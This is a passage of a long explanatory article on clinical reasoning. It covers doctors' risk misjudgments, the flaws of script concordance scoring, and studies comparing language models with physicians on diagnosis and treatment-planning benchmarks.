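Paying doctors for each test lowers the risk threshold at which they test, and pressure to save money raises it. If doctors estimate risk accurately, either change affects the patients nearest the threshold, and doctors still test the highest-risk patients first. Payment alone therefore cannot explain why doctors test some low-risk patients while overlooking high-risk ones, so they must also be misjudging the risk. This is also why telling doctors to test less can do harm. Compared with the shifts that tested most, the shifts that tested least tested fewer of the lowest-risk patients (0.4% rather than 3.0%), but also fewer of the highest-risk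 patients (5.8% rather than 32.3%).

Symptoms account for part of the misjudgment. At the same predicted risk, patients who complained of chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients. Doctors gave too much weight to symptoms and, to a smaller degree, to age and other demographic facts, and too little to past laboratory results and vital signs. Mullainathan and Obermeyer measured how typical each symptom was of a blockage:

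representativeness = share of patients with a blockage who have the symptom ÷ share of patients without one who have it

Chest pain and shortness of breath score above 1, and nausea and dizziness score below 1. The excess testing was concentrated among patients whose symptoms scored above 1, and once the analysis took these symptoms into account, symptoms in general had no clear extra effect. Tversky and Kahneman's representativeness heuristic predicts this pattern. Doctors should test patients with chest pain more, because their risk is higher, but doctors tested them more than that risk justified. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this part of their evidence suggestive, since doctors may have noticed things about these patients that the records did not show.

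The doctors' judgments were also too simple. A statistical model with 49 variables best matched their decisions, while one with 224 best predicted the test results. Doctors gave roughly the right weight to most of the facts they used, but they ignored many weak predictors that were important when combined.

The two studies concern different situations, so this result need not contradict Gigerenzer's group. Green and Mehr's patients were already in hospital with suspected heart disease, so a few questions could sort them fairly well. Mullainathan and Obermeyer included everyone who came to the emergency department, even people with sprained ankles, and had thousands of test results to learn from. With that much data, a model can use more variables before overfitting outweighs the gain. Even so, the best model of this kind used only 224 of the 16,405 available variables.

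The findings partly support both the bias and the knowledge explanations. Giving chest pain too much weight is a cognitive bias. Ignoring the weaker predictors is closer to a gap in knowledge, one that every doctor has because no textbook lists the weights of 224 variables. More experienced doctors tested fewer patients and chose them better, which suggests that doctors learn some of this from experience.

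### What vast knowledge would fix

If Norman's group is right, a reasoner that had read every medical textbook and journal, as a large language model roughly has, should make few mistakes except where the facts of the case are too ambiguous for anyone. Croskerry's view implies that it could still make familiar mistakes, because knowing the rate of a complication does not stop a vivid recent case from coming to mind. It would therefore need a habit of checking its first answer.

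Gigerenzer's group would ask which facts the reasoner uses. Wegwarth and colleagues note that the chess champion Garry Kasparov and the computer Deep Blue both relied on heuristics, because neither could calculate the whole game. A reasoner with a very large memory could still do badly if it gave weight to every detail in a long patient record, and might do better with three well-chosen questions.

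Where the knowledge came from also matters. Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that published case reports typically begin with the patient's age, sex and main symptom, the kinds of facts that doctors overweighted. A clinician or AI that learned medicine from such reports could learn to overweight those facts too, even if it also knew the correct statistics. Learning from the outcomes of hundreds of thousands of visits would make this less likely.

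A researcher can distinguish between some of these predictions by giving the reasoner the same case twice and changing only a striking detail that should not affect the decision, such as a colleague's remark that yesterday's patient died. If knowledge is enough to prevent the error, the plan should stay the same. If the plan changes, the researcher can ask the reasoner for the relevant risks. A reasoner that states them correctly has the knowledge but is not using it.

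## Testing scripts directly: the script concordance test for doctors and AI

Medical schools already use a test close to this experiment, which Charlin, Roy and colleagues (2000) described in *The script concordance test*. Candidates read a case, receive one new fact and say how far it should change their judgment. Each new fact either fits the candidate's script or counts against it. Candidates are told which diagnosis or treatment to consider, so the test skips activation and measures only how they use a new fact once they have the right script in mind.

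Hudon, Phan and colleagues (2025) describe the usual format of the script concordance test in *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*. The candidate reads a short case that leaves some uncertainty, followed by a proposed diagnosis, test or treatment and a new finding. They then rate how the finding affects the proposal on a five-point scale from −2 to +2.

Take the 44-year-old with new high blood pressure. His doctor is thinking of prescribing hydrochlorothiazide and then learns that a sulfonamide antibiotic once gave him a rash. Does the prescription now seem much less appropriate (−2), less appropriate (−1), unchanged (0), more appropriate (+1) or much more appropriate (+2)? The test has no single correct answer. Experienced doctors answer the same question, and their answers set the marks:

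credit = panel members who chose this answer ÷ panel members who chose the most popular answer

Suppose that ten doctors sit on the panel and answer as follows:

| Answer | Panel members | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 |
| −1 | 5 | 5 ÷ 5 = 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 |

A candidate who follows the US drug label, which rules the drug out, would probably choose −2 and get 0.2. One who has read the research on cross-reactions, which found little reason to worry, could choose 0 and get 0.8. A candidate who is mildly worried, like most of the panel, gets full credit.

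The panel members would not get full marks either. Their average on this item is 0.84, or 0.74 if each member's answer is scored against those of the other nine. A score of 70% on such a test can therefore be good.

### Who writes the answer key

Hudon and colleagues, who include Charlin, report that the test separates candidates by level of expertise and gives reliable scores when it has enough items and panel members. The usual recommendation is a panel of 15 to 20.

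The link between expertise and higher scores is weaker evidence of better reasoning than it seems, because experienced doctors supply the scoring key. Other experienced doctors with similar training will tend to match it, whether they reason better or only share the panel's habits. When researchers instead judged doctors against current guidelines, the experienced ones often did worse.

A score also means little without a comparison on the same items. Nseir, Elkalioubie and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students*, compared the test with short-answer questions about managing a case. About 520 students at Lille took both in each of two subjects. In cardiology they averaged 13.5 out of 20 on script concordance and 11.4 on the short answers. In gynaecology they averaged 10.8 and 11.4, respectively. Each exam had only three script concordance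 cases, so a few easy or hard ones could have produced these differences.

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) made the most serious criticism of the test in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*. They reviewed earlier studies, reanalysed the scores from one test and concluded that they could not recommend this way of scoring.

One of their objections is that the scoring key can be logically inconsistent. Suppose five panel members choose +1, four choose −1 and one chooses 0. A candidate who chooses −1, meaning the new fact counts against the treatment, gets 0.8, and one who chooses 0, meaning it makes no difference, gets 0.2. Yet if the five are right, the second candidate is closer to the truth.

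They also objected to the evidence on reliability. Most researchers had reported coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently the items in a test rank the same candidates, but had not checked whether a different panel would produce a different key, which it easily could. If one of the five doctors who chose −1 for the sulfa allergy had chosen 0, 0 would earn full credit and −1 would earn 0.8. Hudon and colleagues still relied on alpha in 2025, reporting a value of 0.76 for their test.

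### Why it pays to avoid the ends of the scale

The most important objection for AI concerns extreme answers. Test writers tend to leave out questions on which the whole panel agrees, since those involve no uncertainty, and panels agree most often when a fact is decisive. On the remaining questions, −2 and +2 therefore earn less credit on average than answers near the middle. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage found that candidates could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing either end of the scale, and that a candidate who answered 0 to every question would have beaten most of those who used the scale as intended.

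Two more invented questions about hydrochlorothiazide show how this happens. In one, the patient's potassium turns out to be low, which is a good reason to hesitate. In the other, his brother takes the same drug without trouble, which is almost irrelevant.

| New fact | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rash after a sulfonamide antibiotic | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Low potassium | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
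| Brother takes the drug without trouble | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

A cautious candidate answers −1, −1 and 0 and scores 100%. A bold candidate agrees with the cautious one on the direction of every fact but answers −2, −2 and 0, and scores 62%. A third candidate, who misses the low potassium and answers 0 three times, scores 60%. The scoring hardly distinguishes the bold candidate, who would have changed the prescription, from the third, who would have left it unchanged.

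Hudon and colleagues defend partial credit by arguing that it captures real variation in expert judgment. That is a good defence when the case leaves room for different choices, as it did for a man with early prostate cancer. But panel members also disagree because some of them don't know the evidence, as they might about the sulfa allergy, and the formula gives credit for both kinds of disagreement. Asking them for their reasons would help separate the two.

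### Ten models and 750 questions

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues turned the test into a benchmark for AI. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025), describes 750 questions from ten sets, nine of them previously unreleased, covering several specialties and countries. They compared the models' results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). The preprint covered four models, and the version NEJM AI published later that year covered ten.

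*Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, the PcMED Project's summary of the published paper, gives the scores of five models. Four are reasoning-tuned, meaning their developers trained them to work through a problem in many written steps before answering.

| Model | Reasoning-tuned | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | Yes | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | No | 63.9% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | Yes | 58.2% |
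| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Google) | Yes | 52.1% |

The models scored much lower than the same kinds of model do on multiple-choice medical exams. They matched or beat students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. Part of the shortfall from 100% comes from the scoring method, under which even the panel members would lose marks, but that does not explain why the models did worse than senior doctors on the same questions.

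McCoy and colleagues also found that the models, especially the reasoning-tuned ones, overused the ends of the scale. The models often failed to recognise facts that should have changed nothing. PcMED Project suggests that training a model to reason step by step might make it less flexible when a case is uncertain. The table gives this idea mixed support, because the best and worst models were both reasoning-tuned. The models also came from different companies and differed in much besides reasoning.

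### Bad judgment or a different use of the scale

A model can lose marks by revising its estimate in the wrong direction, by revising it when it should have left it unchanged, or by revising it too far. Only the last may be harmless. Suppose a finding raises the probability of a diagnosis from 50% to 75%. The scale does not define whether that is "more likely" or "much more likely", so two doctors who agree on 75% can tick different boxes. Doctors who trained together may have learned to use the words in the same way. A model has to guess, and it loses marks for guessing too close to the ends of the scale.

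To help tell these errors apart, researchers could count −2 as −1 and +2 as +1, for both the panel and the candidate, and rescore the answers. In the invented example, the bold candidate rises from 62% to 100%, while the one who always answers 0 falls from 60% to 56%. McCoy and colleagues made their questions public, so researchers could run the same check on the models. If most of the gap between models and senior doctors closed, the models' main fault would be how they use the scale.

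The gap probably would not close completely. ICT&health's *Study* (2025), a news report on the work, reports that the models tried to justify red herrings, which are irrelevant facts that experienced doctors quickly ignore. This often led the models to confident but wrong reasoning, which would be a fault however the examiner labeled the answer boxes. One possible cause is that models learn from many exam questions, in which the writer usually has a reason for mentioning a fact.

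The panel could also be wrong. If a panel of emergency doctors gave chest pain too much weight, as the doctors in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study did, the answer key would contain that error, and a candidate who weighed the facts correctly would lose marks.

Hudon and colleagues replaced the panel of doctors with AI, and their study shows how much depends on who sits on the panel. ChatGPT-4o wrote 32 questions, and three commercial AI systems answered them, each once with the students' course material and once without. These answers formed the scoring key for 25 second-year students, who averaged 22.8 out of 32, or 71%. But on a question about how a normal oxygen level of 97% affects the case for treating pneumonia in hospital, the students averaged only 0.15. The marks alone can't show whether nearly all the students were wrong about a fairly simple point, or the AI panel was wrong or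 had read the scale differently. On four other questions every student got full credit, so those questions couldn't show which students reasoned better.

### Updating step by step

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a different scoring method and cases from real emergency department notes. An emergency physician wrote 194 cases, each with three to five possible diagnoses and evidence presented in stages. Two other physicians rated how each new piece of evidence changed the likelihood of a diagnosis, and a third settled their disagreements. This produced 787 items. The two physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time.

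The researchers scored models with a weighted kappa, which accounts for how far apart two ratings are. Answering +2 when the physicians said +1 is penalized a quarter as much as answering +2 when they said −2. A candidate who gives extreme ratings is therefore penalized much less than under the panel formula. The study also ran two models with and without their extended reasoning, which is a fairer comparison than one between different companies' models.

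| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with physicians on each update | 0.677 | 0.676 | 0.662 | 0.652 |
| Agreement on how the diagnoses rank as evidence arrives | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.636 | 0.591 |
| Number of updates other than "no change" | 354 | 323 | 418 | 737 |

Reasoning did not help either model, and it made Claude's rankings significantly worse. With reasoning, Claude changed its judgment far more often and GPT-5.2 slightly less often. So reasoning does not always make a model overreact to new facts, at least on these cases. Whether it does seems to depend on how the developer trained the model.

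The rankings also help with the question of scale use, since a model can rank diagnoses correctly however it interprets "much more likely". On the final ranking, the two physicians' agreement with each other was 0.766, where 1 is perfect. The best model, GPT-5.2, reached 0.634 against the physicians' agreed answer. So scale use doesn't seem to explain the whole gap between the models and the physicians, although two physicians are a small sample of the profession.

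It is less clear that poor updating is to blame. Mehandru and colleagues found that accuracy fell as evidence accumulated, which they attribute to errors carried over from one step to the next. But GPT-5.2 named the right diagnosis in 69.6% of cases when it got the evidence step by step, and in only 61.3% when it got all the evidence at once. If the model's main weakness were updating, it should have done better when it got everything at once.

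The models did much better when they also received a physician's written reason for each rating. GPT-5.2's agreement on updates rose from 0.677 to 0.795. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the improvement may show a weakness in how models structure their beliefs, since the reasons contained no new facts about the patient. But some of the reasons nearly gave away the answer. One explained that abdominal tenderness is not typical of pulmonary embolism, "making it the least likely diagnosis".

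### Newer models and whole plans

Developers have since replaced the models that McCoy and colleagues tested. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran the same 750 questions on 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, as part of a set of 30 medical benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first across the 19 benchmarks that a program can mark automatically, including this one. Most of those 19 test knowledge, calculation or reading, so the ranking does not show whether newer models have caught up with senior doctors on script concordance. The models in *Medmarks* are also no longer the latest.

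Warner and colleagues also found that the format of a question can change a model's score. On a different test of 100 questions, the scores of xAI's Grok 4 varied by 11 percentage points when the researchers shuffled the answers, but by only 2 points when they repeated the test in the same order. The wording of a five-point scale may therefore affect a model's score too.

There is less evidence about management than the number of questions suggests. The five-point-scale items in *ER-Reason* are all about diagnosis. McCoy and colleagues included management decisions but combined them with diagnoses in their overall scores, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other. A treatment item also asks about one option at a time. Someone could correctly judge that low potassium counts against hydrochlorothiazide and still not know what to prescribe instead, when to repeat the blood test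 or what to ask the patient. Testing whether a candidate can plan treatment requires open-ended cases in which the candidate writes the whole plan and a grader marks it against a rubric, a list of points that experts have agreed on.

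## How AI models and physicians score on open-ended treatment cases

To mark a whole treatment plan, examiners need a rubric that gives credit to more than one reasonable answer. Goh and colleagues wrote such rubrics for *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, using five cases adapted from a podcast series about decisions with no clear right answer. Andrew Parsons, who described Marcus and Tomás, was one of the experts who wrote the cases. For each case, a panel of one researcher, two generalists and two specialists in the relevant field revised a list of points that earn credit over several rounds until they agreed.

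### One patient, 23 points

The published example is a 72-year-old woman with diabetes and poorly controlled high blood pressure who has just had her perforated gallbladder removed. The next day, her heart monitor records three runs of atrial fibrillation, each lasting 15 to 20 seconds, and she feels nothing. On the fourth day, shortly before she is due to go home, she has another run that lasts two hours and stops by itself. Physicians read the case in stages and could not change earlier answers. Goh and colleagues gave points as follows.

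| Question | What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| After the first runs, what else would you check or treat? | 1 for a low-dose blood thinner to prevent clots in the veins; 1 for a thyroid test; 1 each for up to two of a heart ultrasound, a check of blood salts, and a search for triggers such as pain | 4 |
| After the two-hour run, would you start a full-dose blood thinner, and what would influence you? | 2 for yes; 2 for the patient's preference; 2 for a standard stroke-risk score; 1 each for up to three other factors, such as bleeding risk | 9 |
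| Which drug? | 3 for apixaban or any of four alternatives; 1 for a heparin drip | 3 |
| Would you send her home with a heart monitor? Which kind, why, and how would you use the results? | 1 for yes; 1 for a suitable monitor; up to 2 for reasons such as cost; up to 3 for uses of the results | 7 |

One physician, who scored 8, decided against starting the full-dose blood thinner because the surgery was recent and the episodes were short, and would have arranged a monitor and an early cardiology appointment. This physician lost two points because the panel gave credit only for starting the drug, though caution four days after abdominal surgery is not obviously wrong. The physician lost seven more because the only influences they named were medical history, activity level, laboratory results and follow-up, none of which is on the rubric. A physician who scored 21 would have started the drug,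 and mentioned the woman's willingness to take it, its price and her risk of bleeding.

GPT-4 named the stroke and bleeding scores and chose an acceptable drug, but gave no recommendation on whether to start it. It also referred to the patient's mild kidney disease, which is not in the case. Its answer earns about 15 of the rubric's 23 points, with no deduction for the invented kidney disease.

### Ninety-two physicians, with and without GPT-4

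Goh and colleagues recruited 92 physicians, about three-quarters fully qualified and the rest in training. Half could use GPT-4 and their usual reference sources, and the other half only the usual sources. Each physician had an hour to finish as many of the five cases as possible. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group had written them, and their scores agreed well with one another.

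Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, and those without it averaged 35.7%. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the gap was 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). These scores do not mean that the physicians were failing, because the panels tried to list everything that deserved credit, and Goh and colleagues set no threshold for good care.

GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7% over 25 answers, five per case, almost the same as the physicians who used it. If physicians had added their own points to the model's, they should have outscored it on a rubric that only counts points. But the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a physician contribution of several points.

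The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case and finished fewer cases. The extra time alone might have raised their scores, but adjusting for it only reduced GPT-4's benefit from 6.5 to 5.4 points. Adjusting for response length instead reduced the benefit to 3.7 points, as scores rose by about 0.3 points for every 100 characters written. The length adjustment may remove too much of the benefit, because a physician who thinks of another good step needs more words to write it down.

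The graders gave no credit for wrong answers but did not deduct points for them. One physician rated each response for harm without knowing its source. The physician judged harm highly likely in 4.2% of responses written with GPT-4 and 2.9% of the others. Potentially severe harm was about equally common, at 7.7% and 7.5%. One person's ratings can rule out a large increase in harm but not a modest one.

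### From 42% to 89%

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same five cases to o1-preview, an early version of o1. The median scores were:

| Who answered | Median score |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 42% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 41% |
| Physicians with usual resources | 34% |

Only o1-preview's score, in the first row, was new. The other scores came from Goh and colleagues' trial, so no physicians worked on the cases at the same time as o1-preview. Two physicians scored its 15 answers, three for each case, and presumably knew a model had written them. Generous grading could explain a few points, but is unlikely to explain a gap of about 48.

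The same study also compared AI directly with physicians on diagnosis. Two experienced physicians and the finished o1 model gave possible diagnoses for 76 real emergency patients at three stages of their care, and other physicians judged the lists without knowing who wrote them. At the first stage, o1's list contained the right or a very close diagnosis for 67.1% of patients, against 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians. By the time the patients were admitted, the figures were 81.6%, 78.9% and 69.7%. This is the emergency study that Parsons cites, and it did not test treatment plans.

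The 89% score shows that o1-preview could write down nearly everything the panels had thought of. It is weaker evidence that physicians did not know these things, because they spent about 11 minutes on each case and may not have recalled everything they knew. The intern with the kidney patient also knew more than came to mind until somebody supplied a list of categories. Doctors have the same problem at the bedside, however, and a test that they know about but forget to order does not help the patient.

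### Does the longest list win?

In a critique sent to *Science*, which published the study, allenlimd argues that the rubric rewards models for listing everything. According to the critique, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, one question about unexplained weight loss offers 19 points across 22 items, including one point for a CT scan of the abdomen and one for asking whether the patient can afford food. Answers lose no points for ordering unnecessary tests. The critique also notes that o1-preview's lead was largest on these cases and small or absent on tests that reward focused judgment.

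Length alone cannot plausibly explain the whole gap. At Goh and colleagues' rate of 0.3 points per 100 characters, o1-preview would have needed about 16,000 extra characters (2,500 words) per case to gain 48 points. But that rate came from physicians' prose, and a model that writes in dense lists may gain more points per character. A better test is to score the cases with a penalty for unnecessary steps.

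One such score combines two proportions:

precision = appropriate actions recommended ÷ all actions recommended

recall = appropriate actions recommended ÷ all appropriate actions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a case has ten appropriate actions. A doctor recommends six of them and nothing else, while a model recommends nine of them and eleven unnecessary ones.

| | Recall (what a simple list of points rewards) | Precision | F1 |
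|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 60% | 100% | 75% |
| Model | 90% | 45% | 60% |

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, used a version of F1 that gives more weight to more harmful errors. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm across 100 real cases in which a physician had written to a specialist for advice. In the updated results, 20 recent models made potentially severe errors in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, while doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions. Nearly all the models had lower recall than precision, whereas models that recommend everything would be expected to have higher recall than precision.

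Physicians also scored below the leading AI models on this measure. Wu and colleagues had 101 qualified generalists write plans for six cases each, some with ordinary resources, some with GPT-5.4 and some with any tool they liked. Plans written with AI available scored higher than those written with ordinary resources, but still below those of the leading models working alone. Physicians often left out good suggestions that the model had made. They exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average, so most cannot have questioned it at length. Combining the model's suggestions with the physician's would have scored better than either alone, because each included things the other lacked.

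In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) were stricter about extra answers. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The questions had several correct options, and a model earned full credit only if it chose all of them and nothing else. The models often failed more than 80% of the questions about the early list of possible diagnoses. Their average accuracy, which allowed partial credit, was about 13 percentage points higher on management questions.

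The all-or-nothing rule explains part of that failure rate. A model that judges each option correctly 85% of the time will get a ten-option question completely right only about 20% of the time (0.85^10). Questions with fewer options are easier to get completely right, and the management questions came late in each case, after the researchers had given the models the examination and test results, whether or not the models' earlier answers were right. So the result does not show that treatment is generally easier than diagnosis for models. Rao and colleagues had no physicians take the test and left the models' optional reasoning settings off.

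*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, Mass General Brigham's announcement of its own team's results, gives the models overall scores from 64% to 78%. Each score is the area of a five-sided chart with one corner for each kind of question, so it rises roughly with the square of accuracy. A model that was 80% accurate on every kind would score 64%, and one that was 88% accurate would score 77%. The models are therefore closer in accuracy than the scores suggest.

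The strongest support for the complaint about long lists comes from a study described in Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026), in which 24 AI systems wrote plans for 200 real outpatient and emergency visits. At Medicare prices, the AI plans averaged $314 per visit and the physicians' plans $97. Extra tests and extra referrals contributed about equally to the difference. In two-thirds of the visits, the physician ordered no tests, while every AI system recommended some. Telling the AI systems to keep costs down narrowed the gap but did not close it.

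Some of the extra tests might have found something, and physicians' plans are not a standard of good care. But doctors treat many minor complaints correctly without a test, and it is hard to believe that all of these patients needed one. Wu and colleagues could easily miss unnecessary testing. A needless blood test does little harm, so it barely lowers a score weighted by harm, and the patients' physicians had already decided that specialist advice was needed. A model inclined to do more will look better in such cases than in patients with colds.

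Models' tendency to recommend unnecessarily expensive care may be fixable. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system diagnosed simulated cases more accurately than generalists while choosing cheaper tests, though this was a test of diagnosis under controlled conditions.

### Newer models in simulated consultations

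*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared eight physicians in Poland, three of them in training, with Doctorina, a commercial AI system, and four general-purpose models. The physicians and the AI systems questioned simulated patients in 150 invented primary care cases, then wrote plans. Reviewers rated each plan as a whole, from excellent to very poor, instead of counting points. The table gives the average ratings, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

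| | Tests and investigations | Initial treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| Doctorina | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 |

Reviewers rated 26.3% of the physicians' treatment plans poor or very poor, compared with 5.3% of Claude Opus 5's. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Doctorina, which is a reason for caution about its score but not about Claude's. The four general-purpose models were reviewed in a separate round from Doctorina and the physicians, so small differences between the two groups mean little. Reviewers may also prefer more detailed plans, even when they aren't scoring against a checklist.

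The study also offers some evidence that diagnosis and management are separate skills. Doctorina's diagnostic accuracy correlated only weakly (0.14) with the rating of its treatment. In 14 cases it missed the main diagnosis but still earned good or excellent ratings for both its tests and its treatment, perhaps because similar illnesses often call for the same first steps. In 23 cases it got the diagnosis right but was rated below "good" on its tests, its treatment or both.

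### What Parsons thinks doctors do better

Parsons accepts that AI is good at diagnosis and can set out treatment options with their statistics, but he argues that doctors are still better at weighing the options. He says a doctor decides which option matters most for a particular patient, knows what that patient has been through and can accept, makes the decision with the patient, and revisits the uncertainty as circumstances change. He doesn't cite any study that compares doctors with AI in these abilities.

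Evidence since GPT-4 favours the models on knowledge of treatment options. Goh and colleagues' rubrics mostly test that knowledge. Script concordance questions test it in part, but senior doctors did better than the models on those.

Prioritising is harder to test, because scoring against a checklist doesn't reward a doctor for leaving out less important steps. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more suitable test, in which physicians and models chose preventive care for two patients, in a short visit and a long one. The researchers scored the choices by the expected years of life gained. Four models did significantly better than the physicians in three of the four situations, and one model did in the fourth. Neither the physicians nor any model reached the best possible score. So some models can rank options well when the benefits are measurable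 and time is limited. In the cost study, where the plan could be any length, the models did little to limit their recommendations.

The written cases barely test how well a physician or model knows the patient. The 72-year-old woman has no preferences to discover. A physician earns two points for writing that her preference matters, and would earn the same two points whether she dreaded bleeding or a stroke. A test of this skill would give a patient actor a strong feeling, such as Marcus's horror of waiting, to reveal only if the doctor or model asked. Points would then depend on whether the plan changed in response.

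The doctor in Parsons's example also has the advantage of having treated Tomás for years. A hospital doctor meeting him for the first time would have no more information about his friend's radiation than a chatbot does, and an AI model with a record of his earlier conversations might have more. The comparison then depends on who has the information, and a model that has it may reason no worse than the doctor.

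Researchers have tested how AI and physicians negotiate and revise treatment over time, but only in simulation. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE, Google's conversational medical system, with 21 primary care physicians from Canada and India. Patient actors played 100 scenarios by text chat, each with three visits, and reported new symptoms, test results and reactions to treatment at the later visits. AMIE and the physicians could consult the same UK guidelines. Specialists rated the plans without knowing who had written them.

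| Share of plans that specialists rated favourably | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall: AMIE | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Plan appropriate overall: physicians | 72% | 80% | 81% |
| Treatment precise enough: AMIE | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Treatment precise enough: physicians | 62% | 65% | 67% |

The physicians did not significantly outperform AMIE on any of the 15 measures. Liévin and colleagues also had specialists and patient actors rate ten features of management reasoning, such as building a relationship with the patient and monitoring and adjusting the plan. These features were apparently taken from those that Cook and colleagues had identified in their videos. About half of the comparisons were ties. In the median comparison, raters preferred AMIE in 47% of cases and the physicians in 7%.

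This is evidence against Parsons's claim that AI cannot return to a problem as things change. AMIE keeps a running summary of the patient across visits and changed its plans appropriately when new results came in. But the visits were only a day or two apart, and the scenarios had definite answers based on guidelines. Such scenarios suit a system designed to retrieve and cite guidelines, and they leave out patients like Tomás, whose other illness is the reason to depart from the usual plan.

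Physicians did worse partly because of the format. In a clinic, the ordering system fills in the usual dose of a drug and a pharmacist checks it, so a physician may not be used to typing out every detail. Physicians also couldn't see or hear the patient in a text chat. They would have the same disadvantage with patients who choose to consult by text, though, so this is only partly a flaw in the test.

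### Plans for real patients

AMIE no longer outscored physicians in its first study with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston primary care clinic chatted with a newer version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. Physicians supervised every chat and never had to stop one for safety. AMIE wrote a treatment plan that neither the patient nor the clinician saw, and the researchers took the clinician's plan from the patient's record.

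For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, three physicians per case rated the AI's and the clinicians' plans without knowing which was which. The ratings did not differ significantly for appropriateness or safety. The clinicians' plans were rated significantly more practical and more cost-effective, which fits the finding about expensive AI plans.

That result favours Parsons's view, but the clinicians also had more information. AMIE had only its chat with the patient, while the clinicians received the transcript, which some did not read, and examined or at least spoke to the patient. AMIE's plans might have been more practical if its input had included the examination findings, what the patient could afford and which appointments the clinic had free. The clinicians were not always the patients' regular doctors, so their advantage may have come more from knowing the clinic than from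 knowing the patient. The study excluded patients with mental health complaints, for whom a doctor's knowledge of the person may matter most.

A trial can avoid arguments about how to score plans by measuring what happens to the patients. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports such a trial in Kenyan primary care, where clinicians could use decision support from GPT-4o. The rate of treatment failure within 14 days did not improve significantly. GPT-4o is much older than the models that now score highest, and many primary care patients recover within two weeks whatever the clinician does, so better advice has little room to improve outcomes. The clinicians may also have disregarded good suggestions, as the physicians in Wu and colleagues' study did. Marcus's and Tomás's plans would be even harder to judge by outcomes, since it could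 take 15 years to find out whether either man's cancer had spread.

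## Whether AI models have scripts and biases of their own

A model can outscore doctors and still make the same mistakes, or new ones that nobody is used to checking for. Goh and colleagues suggest that LLMs are good at diagnosis because predicting the next word resembles the way illness scripts come to a doctor's mind, and Parsons makes a similar comparison. If they are right, models may share some of doctors' errors as well as their strengths.

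### Predicting words and activating scripts

An LLM reads text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. Medical writing about an overweight 55-year-old woman with pain under her ribs after dinner often goes on to mention gallstones, so a model trained on it gives "gallstones" a high probability after that description. The same details bring the gallstone script to a doctor's mind.

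By this reasoning, models should be worse at management. A management script depends on the individual patient and on many non-medical factors, such as whether the hospital can organise follow-up. Goh and colleagues were therefore surprised that GPT-4 improved physicians' treatment plans. They suggest that consulting the model made physicians pause and consider the patient's situation. They also note that developers tune models on people's ratings, which favour empathetic answers, and that this may have influenced what the physicians wrote.

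The detailed scores from their trial only partly support the theory. As it predicts, physicians with GPT-4 gained more on questions about diagnosis (12.1 points) than on questions about management (6.1 points), although the diagnosis figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 21.0). But contrary to the theory, they gained 6.2 points on questions that depended on the particular patient and only 3.3, which could be chance, on general knowledge of management. The gains may be less surprising than they seemed, because guidelines and published cases are full of advice on management, and a written case has already put the patient's circumstances into words.

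A script leads a doctor to expect findings that nobody has mentioned and to assume typical values for missing details. Researchers can look for both in a model. Correct diagnoses alone don't show that a model has anything like a script, since it could link symptoms to disease names without any expectations about the rest of the case.

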